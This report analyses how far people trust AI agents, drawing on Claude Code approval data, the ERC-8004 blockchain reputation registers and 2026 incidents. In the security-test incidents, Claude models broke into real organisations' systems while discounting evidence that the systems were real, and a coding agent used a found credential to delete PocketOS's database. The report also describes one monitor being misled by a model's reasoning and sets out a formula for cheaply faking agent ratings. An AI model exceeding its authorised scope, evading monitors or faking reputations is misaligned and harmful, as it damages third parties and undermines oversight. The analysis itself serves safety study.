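Except for the new task, the reassessment should come before the change takes effect. A company can do this if it chooses when to install a new model, but some vendors update a hosted model under the same name. To detect such updates, the manufacturer could run the same 20 test orders every night and investigate when the answers differ more than usual. It should also give each set of test results an expiry date, perhaps after six months, because suppliers, prices and the way staff use the agent can change without anyone recording it.

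## Records of agents in use

When people use agents for real work rather than in arranged tests, records of their settings, approvals and reviews show how far they trust the agents. Anthropic holds a large private record of this kind about users of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anyone can read the records in ERC-8004, a set of registers on blockchains.

### What changes as users gain experience

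Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers people who started using Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval, so the agent never stopped to ask permission. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops).

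Anthropic concludes that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

Experienced users may interrupt more often because they use automatic approval more, rather than because they are more watchful. Someone who has turned off approval prompts can object only by interrupting. Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when approval is automatic. The overall rate would be 5% with a fifth of turns on automatic approval and 9% with two-fifths, so the change of mode alone could produce both published rates. A better measure of watchfulness would add up refusals and interruptions and compare the total with the number of mistakes the agent made.

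Many user interruptions have little to do with mistakes. Claude sorted 500,000 of them by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction; in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much; and in 7%, the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

The rise in automatic approval has other possible explanations. Users who preferred it from the start may have been more likely to keep using the product. Those who reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the study were unusually heavy users, averaging about five sessions a day. If users who preferred automatic approval from the start were 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, the share using it would double from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their habits. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may have wanted automatic approval from the start but taken a while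 to find the setting. Harder tasks could explain part of the rise in interruptions, since experienced users may attempt work that needs more input from them.

Following the same people on similar tasks would help separate these explanations. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each, which is too few to see how an individual changes.

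The February study also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. About 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Claude classified these actions too, and sometimes wrongly recorded a person as involved, so the real rates of involvement may be lower. Anthropic also couldn't tell real work from tests, and did not know, for example, whether the agents' financial trades went through.

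### Approvals and bypasses

Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them. This is plausible because its 1,053 paid testers stopped so few dangerous commands, but the approval and rejection rates don't prove it. If 98% of prompts are for harmless commands, a perfectly careful user would approve 98% of them. Plans also give users more to disagree with, and a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design.

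Many users have turned off some or all permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Of these rules, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. The second kind is nearly as broad, because a Python program can delete files or send data to a stranger. Someone who writes such a rule to stop one annoying prompt may give the agent far more authority than they would knowingly trust it with.

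Changes to default settings make later usage figures harder to interpret as evidence of trust. On 14 August, Anthropic began making automatic screening by its classifier the default for new sessions on several plans. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Much of that increase may come from the removal of prompts rather than from greater trust in the agent.

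The customers in Vorwerck's article trust the agent more with some tasks than with others. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses automatic screening for all coding but checks each of Claude's reviews of colleagues' work before it goes out. Another, at the payroll company Gusto, approves every action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health has stopped the classifier from approving messages to other people. Similarly, the students in Pochampally and colleagues' study wanted their agent to ask before it emailed a professor. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the product, so they may be more careful than most.

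The classifier blocked at least one action in roughly 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but the count includes false alarms. A company that keeps such a log should have someone review a sample of the blocked actions.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared harm under the two kinds of approval. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic screening.

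Screening was still optional, and the users who turned it on may have been more concerned about security or may have been doing different work. The difference between the two groups therefore does not show that screening prevents about 60% of serious harm. A randomised experiment would assign the kind of approval by chance, so the groups should otherwise be similar.

The flags add a less obvious problem. Imagine 100,000 sessions of each kind, with serious harm in 24 of each, so that the two are equally safe:

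| | Manual approval | Automatic screening |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with serious harm | 24 | 24 |
| Sessions flagged, including all the harmful ones | 381 | 1,000 |
| Harm rate among flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The invented figures reproduce Anthropic's percentages because the software flags more harmless sessions under screening. This could happen if, for instance, an attempt that the classifier blocks still triggers a flag. The comparison could instead understate the benefit of screening, because screened sessions probably last longer and so give the agent more chances to do harm.

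Using a model as the grader is a further weakness. If the grader has the same blind spots as the classifier, it will miss some of the harm that the classifier let through.

The experiment with paid testers found an effect in the same direction, which makes this result more believable. To measure the size of the benefit, Anthropic could randomly assign willing accounts to one mode or the other, then grade a random sample of all their sessions, flagged or not.

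### A public register of agents

Nobody outside Anthropic can recount those sessions. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers maintain, which anyone can read, and to which anyone can add for a fee. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed using the Ethereum blockchain to let agents from different organisations find and assess one another without a central platform. The standard has three registers:

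- The identity register gives each agent a number and points to a file that describes the agent's services and how to reach them.
- The reputation register stores feedback. Anyone except the agent's owner or authorised operators can post a score, with optional labels and a link to evidence such as a payment.
- The validation register would let an agent ask a named validator to check a particular piece of work, perhaps by doing it again.

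In the first draft, only clients that the agent had authorised could leave feedback. This would have kept out strangers with a grudge, but an agent could have refused to authorise a dissatisfied client. According to a later draft on Ethereum's standards site, authorisation only partly prevents spam, since an operator can authorise its own false clients. The version now in use no longer requires authorisation.

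Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every entry in the identity and reputation registers on three blockchains, from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May. The validation register was not running on any of the three blockchains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
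| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged records are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing a score past 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Of more than 170,000 registered agents, only about 12,000 had a valid file that listed a service. The paper's abstract calls these services live, but an agent counted if its file listed one, so the number that worked may be smaller. The number of registrations is therefore a poor measure of how many agents are doing business. An empty registration isn't necessarily a sign of fraud. People also reserve web addresses long before they build a site, and some platforms register identities in bulk to hand out to users.

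### What a rating costs

Scores in the register often measure different things, so an average of them has no clear meaning. Some reviewers use a scale of 0 to 100, some use 0 to 5, and others post yes or no, a response time or an agent's revenue in dollars. On Ethereum, even scores labelled "review" mix the 5-point and 100-point scales.

It is also easy to move. The register accepts enormous positive and negative values, so a single record can shift an agent's average to any target:

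```
score to post = (n + 1) × target − n × current average
```

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. One false score of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Limiting scores to 0–100 would stop this attack, but most agents have so few ratings that a handful of perfect scores would still raise their averages. On each blockchain, the median agent needed only one additional perfect score to bring its average above 90.

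Posting a record costs only the blockchain's fee. At the median fee on Base, someone could replace all 122,798 feedback records there for about $330. The median agent with traceable payments on Base had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a false rating. The cost of faking a reputation would be negligible for an agent handling orders worth thousands of dollars.

At least 98.7% of the records on each blockchain cited neither a payment nor a task. Xiong and colleagues also found that only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of digital-dollar payment that agents commonly use. Some of the others may have paid in another way or reviewed a free service, but a reader of the register can't tell them apart from people who never used the agent.

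Reputations do not carry over between blockchains either. Among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the two sets of scores were essentially uncorrelated.

### How the study inferred coordination

A new blockchain account needs some currency before it can pay fees, and the blockchain records which account sent it. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's first funding and treated reviewers as a coordinated group if the same account had funded them, directly or through another reviewer. They ignored funding from smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) because many unrelated people may use the same one.

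Accounts can share a funder for innocent reasons. A company may fund accounts for its staff. Singh (2026) points out in *What is ERC-8004?* that services can pay the fees for their users' reviews, and a service might do this by sending each user some currency. Cryptocurrency exchanges also pay out to many unrelated customers, often from ordinary accounts that the rule doesn't exclude.

The payment data give some reason to take such errors seriously. On Base, 770 records cited proof of payment, and the method flagged 713 of them. But 668 of the 770 cited payments that did take place, all into one marketplace's escrow account, so at least 611 of the flagged reviews cited a real payment. These reviews may have come from real customers whose accounts someone else had funded, or from operators paying their own agents, and the funding rule can't distinguish between the two.

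The reviewers' behaviour supports the finding in some cases. One operator on Base funded 80 accounts through a smart contract. Each account scored ten agents 100, and 79 of the 80 did nothing afterwards. Independent customers are very unlikely to behave like that. The shared-funder rule would have missed this group because the funding came through a contract, so the method can undercount coordination as well as overcount it.

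Coordinated feedback doesn't always promote an agent, though on Ethereum it often appears to. For agents there with a valid file, a listed service and some unflagged feedback, removing the flagged records lowered the median score by 15.9 points. On BNB Smart Chain, removing them typically raised scores, by a median of 9.1 points. An automated service that checks thousands of agents from 20 accounts could produce similar records without meaning to deceive anyone, but the register would still count its one opinion 20 times. The number of reviewers therefore overstates the number of independent judgements, whether or not anyone was dishonest.

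Other analyses support the more basic finding that few registered agents have customers. OB-David's forum post *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, which uses Ethereum data up to 9 June, reports that about 95% of agents had no clients and that agents rarely rated one another. This matches Xiong and colleagues' count, in which 95% of Ethereum's agents had no ratings. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that also found many registrations and little activity. Replies to the forum post objected that most work between agents happens off the blockchain, so the market may be busier than the public record shows.

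### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues propose a repair for each weakness but haven't built or tested them. Most leave a way around:

| Weakness | Proposed repair | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Many identities are placeholders | One standard test of whether an agent is live | A useless service can be live too |
| Scores use different scales | A fixed unit and range for each label | Two reviewers may still mean different things by 80 |
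| One record can move the average | A median or trimmed average, with a limit on each reviewer's influence | With two honest ratings, three false ones control the median |
| Feedback needs no evidence of a transaction | A verifiable payment or task for each record | An operator can pay its own agent from another account |
| False feedback costs almost nothing | A deposit, or weight that depends on the amount paid | Honest reviewers pay too, and may stop reviewing |
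| One person can control many reviewers | A cap on each funder's or verified person's influence | Unrelated customers may share a funder |

Taking the median of an agent's ratings resists false scores well when the agent has hundreds of honest ratings, but rated agents on Ethereum had an average of two records each. Three false ratings there would cost about 17 cents.

Some developers have adopted partial fixes, which help only the people who use them. One version of the software limits scores to the range 0 to 100, and a service called Helixa ignores the raw average and calculates its own score.

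The official standard, ERC-8004, was still a draft in September 2026, according to Singh, writing for the blockchain infrastructure company Alchemy. Its developers had withdrawn the validation register for further work, but its other two registers were running on more than twenty networks. An owner can sell an agent's identity along with its ratings, so a previous operator may have earned the agent's good record. Registrations have kept growing, and *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) puts the number of agent identities in blockchain markets at more than 550,000 by October.

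### Limiting the loss from a false reputation

An operator can also build a good reputation honestly and then use it to commit one large fraud. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this choice. A better reputation gives the operator more to lose by cheating, but it also gives the operator access to more of other people's money. Cheap new identities make cheating more attractive. Requiring a deposit that the operator forfeits for misconduct makes cheating less attractive, but also makes honest work more expensive.

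In the developers' discussion of *ERC-8004*, the two-person team behind AgentBond describes a scheme in which an agent locks up its own money before it accepts a job, and the client receives the money if the job fails. If the agent and client disagree, two of three reviewers decide. This compensates the client but makes the outcome depend on the reviewers, so there must also be reason to trust them.

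Zhang and colleagues instead limit how much anyone can pay a stranger. Each agent extends a fixed amount of trust, measured in money, to agents it knows. Suppose the purchasing agent extends $500 to a shipping agent, which extends $300 to a new carrier. The purchasing agent can then pay the carrier up to $300 through that path. A $300 payment ties up $300 of trust along the path until the purchasing agent reports how the job went. A good or neutral report frees that trust for other payments, and a bad one removes it permanently.

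If the carrier is a fraud, inventing 10,000 satisfied customers won't raise the limit. Those customers can extend any amount of trust to one another, but money from honest agents still has to cross the $300 link.

An attacker could also pose as a buyer and post false complaints to destroy trust between honest agents, but it must first pay honest sellers for real work. If paths are limited to four links, each dollar it pays lets it destroy at most three dollars of trust.

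The design needs some participants that everyone accepts as honest from the start, much as EigenTrust does. Authorising a common payment on Ethereum also costs between $0.04 and $0.21, which is trivial for a $4,800 order but far too much for many payments between agents. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report in *Anduin* that the median payment in a dataset of 66 million such payments was one cent.

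Ramji and colleagues, who work at the digital-currency company Circle, replace reviews with those payments. Suppose the manufacturer has paid a price-data service $100. Another company has paid the same service $60 and a new freight-quoting service $40. In the simplest version of their method, the freight service's rating is the smallest of these three amounts, $40. A fraudster can fake the payment to the freight service by paying itself, but it must also spend $40 at the price-data service, which it doesn't control, so it won't get that money back.

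In tests on 813 buyers, one version of the method ranked first the service that the buyer chose next in 23.6% of cases, compared with 3.7% for a ranking by number of customers. Manipulating the ratings cost 20% of what the targeted buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% under an ordinary "customers like you also bought" method. That is a large improvement, but the amounts are small. Buyers in the full dataset had spent about $37 on average, and 20% of that is about $7.50. The test also measured whether the method predicted buyers' choices, not whether they were satisfied, and people sometimes pay for bad work.

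### Private and public records compared

Anthropic's record is much richer. The company can follow a Claude Code session from the user's first request to the agent's last action. But the record covers only Anthropic's models, mostly in software development, and Anthropic, which sells the product, decides which figures to publish. Privacy rules also prevent its researchers from reading the sessions behind many of those figures, so they rely on Claude to classify the sessions.

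The public register is easier to check than the private record. Xiong and colleagues and OB-David could count the same agents without anyone's permission, and a reader who doubts the funding rule can apply a different one. But false entries look like real ones and typically cost less than six cents each. Publishing the private record wouldn't solve this problem, because operators have a reason to fake ratings once ratings bring in business.

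Neither record directly measures how well agents do their work. Approval rates show how much people trust an agent, and ratings show what reviewers chose to post. The manufacturer can judge its own purchasing agent more directly, because it sees every order and eventually learns whether the parts were right. It has no such record for a shipping agent it finds in a public register. In that case, it should ignore the average score and look for feedback that comes from companies it already knows and is linked to payments it can trace. For most agents it will find none, so the sensible first job is a small delivery whose loss would do little harm.

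## Incidents and surveys of organisations

Approval logs and ratings mostly record ordinary work, while incident reports cover the exceptions. A good report shows how an agent came to have more authority than it deserved. Three cases from 2026 are documented well enough to compare. Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests that Anthropic thought were sealed off. A coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Amazon tried to keep out a shopping agent that its customers had chosen to use.

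| | Security tests | PocketOS | Amazon and Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's authority | Permission to attack a fictional target, plus internet access that nobody intended | A routine task, plus whatever a stray credential allowed | The customer's permission to shop, but not Amazon's |
| Grounds for it | A belief that the test environment was sealed | None for the credential, which the agent found | The customer's own account and instructions |
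| First sign of trouble | Another company's disclosure of a similar incident | The missing database | By Amazon's account, an agent disguised as an ordinary browser |
| Who noticed | Anthropic, up to seven months later | PocketOS, within ten minutes | Amazon |
| What they withdrew | All cybersecurity tests, on the first day of the review | Nothing in time to matter | Access, through blocks that failed and an injunction that courts later lifted |
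| Conditions for restoring it | Sealed environments, written limits and live monitoring | The host recovered the data and made deletions reversible | A court ruling, with no test of the agent |

### Break-ins during security tests

Anthropic measures its models' hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's alignment assessment of September 2026 covers four incidents, all in exercises built by one outside partner. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In seven runs, a model entered the systems of real organisations.

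The models had permission to attack only the fictional target, but they could reach the whole internet. None of the prompts stated which systems were off limits. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products, because the tests are meant to measure a model's full ability.

The incidents caused real but limited harm. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems ran before the repository's security software removed it about an hour later.

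On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic began reviewing its own records on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By 24 July it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, which nobody at the company had noticed at the time. It told the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not detected anything.

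Anthropic took months to check its records, though it stopped the tests quickly once it did. Its first search also missed a set of records. In August, staff gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, found a fourth incident, from January. They then widened the search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found no other case as serious.

### What the models made of the evidence

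In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. By September it had changed its mind and concluded that the models had discounted considerable evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

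The change came partly from *resampling*, in which researchers restart a model from a chosen point in the record after editing what it sees. When they gave Mythos 5 clearer signs that the systems were real, it became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions changed little. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same computer output without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real.

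Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. A clear statement of scope might well have stopped Opus 4.7, but the experiments give less reason to think it would have stopped Mythos 5.

An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most cases when researchers reran it. The first run is therefore weak evidence of good judgement.

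In the models' defence, Anthropic had told them something false. The manufacturer would be doing something similar if it told its purchasing agent that it was using a practice system while the agent's orders went to real suppliers. The agent could hardly be blamed for the first order, but if a supplier then asked where to deliver 400 frames, a trustworthy agent would stop and check.

Anthropic also ran its monitoring software on the records of the three incidents it had studied in depth. New monitors that can block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents. A separate monitor, which reviews models' reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. The good results may overstate the monitors' performance,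 because the developers already knew what these incidents looked like.

### Starting the tests again

By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed its cybersecurity tests, both internally and with outside partners. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the new conditions for partners:

- The environment has no internet access by default, and someone verifies this before every evaluation.
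- The model first tries to escape under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sealed environment.
- The partner confirms that the exercise has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look for a way around it.
- The prompt states the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as facts about the environment.
- A monitor that knows the limits watches each run, and alerts a person and ends the exercise if the model crosses them.

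The instruction about wording also applies to ordinary agents. If an agent is told "You cannot order above $5,000" and someone misconfigures the limit, the statement becomes false, and the agent may conclude that a larger order is allowed. The instruction "Do not order above $5,000" would still apply.

These conditions mostly improve containment, which makes sense because the models are only partly fixed. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the rates may not carry over to real systems.

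The tests also resumed before METR finished its investigation. In September, Anthropic announced an agreement that gives METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. Waiting for METR's results would have allowed an independent check of the repair, but it would have delayed tests that are themselves a safety measure.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, reports that the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and the backups stored on the same volume. The agent had found and used a credential that PocketOS had created for managing web domains.

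Railway, a cloud company, hosted the database. Its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) confirms that the credential was long-lived, covered the whole account, and was stored on a developer's machine. PocketOS had never decided to trust the agent with its database. A trust score or an autonomy level would have made no difference unless it also controlled which credentials the agent could access.

OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. Crane told Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, which was fast for a person. But the deletion took only nine seconds, so even instant revocation at that point would have been too late to prevent it.

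A delay before the deletion took effect would have helped. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the programming interface the agent used deleted data at once. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that the interface had always run whatever command an authenticated user sent, because automated scripts relied on this. Railway has since recovered the data and extended the 48-hour period to the interface. This protects against accidental deletion by any agent or script, but not against an agent using a stray credential to copy customers' records.

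Crane and Railway both had reasons to present the story their own way. Crane's account also blames Railway and the AI industry, while Abdelwahab emphasises that the agent bypassed protections Railway had already built. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* found no comparable statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Crane and Railway agree that the agent used a credential it had found and that Railway's interface carried out the deletion immediately, so these facts are the most reliable. The agent's written "confession" is much weaker evidence, because a model's account of its own mistake may be no more accurate than Mythos 5's account of its surroundings.

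The OECD entry for this case lists "significant data loss", but Railway later restored everything. Incident records can quickly go out of date, so anyone who adds up losses from them needs to look for later corrections.

### When a service bars a user's agent

An agent can also lose access without malfunctioning. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose built-in agent, the Assistant, can shop for its user. In late 2025, Amazon demanded that Perplexity keep the agent out of its store, and then sued. Amazon alleged that the Assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The CFAA is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

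Amazon says the two companies agreed to pause shopping by Perplexity's AI agent in 2024 and that Perplexity later disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying.

On 9 March 2026, a district court barred the Assistant from Amazon's store. It held that Amazon was likely to win because Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had. An appeals court suspended the order about a week later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026).

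On 4 August the appeals court threw out the order, for reasons set out in WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Comet runs on the user's own computer. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for using the page, but only the browser exchanges data with Amazon. The court concluded that Perplexity does not access Amazon; the user does, with the Assistant's help. It also worried that a ruling for Amazon could expose customers to criminal liability. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its decision in place in September.

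The ruling covers only "access" under the anti-hacking law and leaves open claims based on contracts or other legal wrongs. It also depends on how Comet works. If the purchasing agent ran on its vendor's servers and connected directly to a supplier's site, the decision would protect the vendor much less. The law firm therefore advises companies to avoid such direct connections.

The court also did not order Amazon to admit the agent. A supplier can still try to block agents, but it first has to recognise them, which is hard when an agent looks like an ordinary browser. The supplier can then either admit disguised agents or put human customers through more checks. If agents identified themselves, it could instead accept small orders from them and ask a person to confirm large ones. But operators will have little reason to identify their agents if suppliers respond by blocking them all.

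Neither court had to decide whether the Assistant shops reliably. Amazon may have had good security reasons for refusing it, but Amazon also has its own shopping assistant. A refusal by a service that competes with an agent is therefore weak evidence that the agent is unsafe.

### The European Commission's powers

The incidents during security tests have drawn the strongest official response. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their availability in the EU, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

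Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the European Commission's AI Office was looking into both OpenAI and Anthropic by October, and that formal investigations could begin as early as December. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. It had not announced any decision to investigate or any finding of a violation.

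Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover these incidents because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The argument seems strongest for Anthropic's internal research model, which the company did not intend for general release, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). But the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". It is unclear whether these tests count as such, because the companies meant to test their models in isolation but the models reached real systems anyway. If such accidents stay within the exemption, the Commission's new powers will be weakest during the tests in which developers deliberately remove a model's safeguards.

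These powers would do little to help a company like PocketOS. The Commission can put pressure on a model's developer, but PocketOS's losses also depended on a credential left on a laptop and a hosting service that deleted data immediately.

### Counting cases

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells data security software, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. More importantly, the count can't be converted into a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents were in use. About one agent in 53 caused damage if the cases came from 10,000 agents, but only about one in 53,000 if they came from ten million. Companies also keep many failures private, while a dramatic one may appear in several collections.

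Anthropic's review is unusual because it gives the total number of runs. It initially found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. This rate is a poor estimate of how often agents fail, because four of the six runs came from the same exercise and the first search missed an incident. The models also had their safeguards off and were instructed to attack something, which is very different from a routine task such as buying brake cables.

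### Asking companies about their agents

A survey can reach companies that would never publish an incident report. In one reported by Cawley (2026), more than half of UK firms said an AI agent had "gone rogue" and affected their business or customers. The survey appears to come from Dataiku, which sells AI software. "Gone rogue" could mean anything from a wrong email to a deleted database.

The headline figure also counts firms, not agents. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of causing a noticeable problem in a year, independently of the others. A firm with one agent then has a 1% chance of reporting a problem, while a firm with 70 agents has about a 50% chance. The same survey result could therefore come from fairly reliable agents at firms with many of them or very unreliable agents at firms with only a few.

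Firms can report only the incidents they notice. In early July 2026, Anthropic did not know that its models had broken into outside companies, and at least two of those companies did not know either. All of them could honestly have told a survey that no such break-in had happened. A firm with better monitoring may look worse in a survey because it finds more of its failures.

For trust management, it would be more useful to know whether companies keep a list of their agents, give each one an owner, and can shut one off. Independent figures on these points are hard to find. The wording of survey questions would matter a great deal, because a manager can easily say yes to a general question without checking.

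| Topic | Question that invites a yes | Question that requires a check |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Do you keep a list of your AI agents? | How many agents used your systems last week without being on the list? |
| Owner | Does every agent have a named owner? | When an agent last failed, how long did its owner take to respond? |
| Shut-off | Can you shut down an agent? | When did you last do so, and what kept running afterwards? |

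Even careful survey answers don't show whether a control works. Suppose 80% of firms say they can shut off an agent, and researchers ask a random sample of those firms to do it. If only half succeed, about 40% of all firms have a working shut-off. A larger survey would measure the 80% more precisely, but it wouldn't measure how many of those firms can actually shut off an agent.

The manufacturer can run this test itself. At a quiet time, someone other than the purchasing manager could ask for the agent to be stopped, without warning the agent's owner. Staff would time the response and spend the next day looking for orders, scheduled jobs and credentials that were still active. They should also search developers' machines for credentials the agent could have found, because PocketOS's agent did its damage with a credential nobody had meant to give it.
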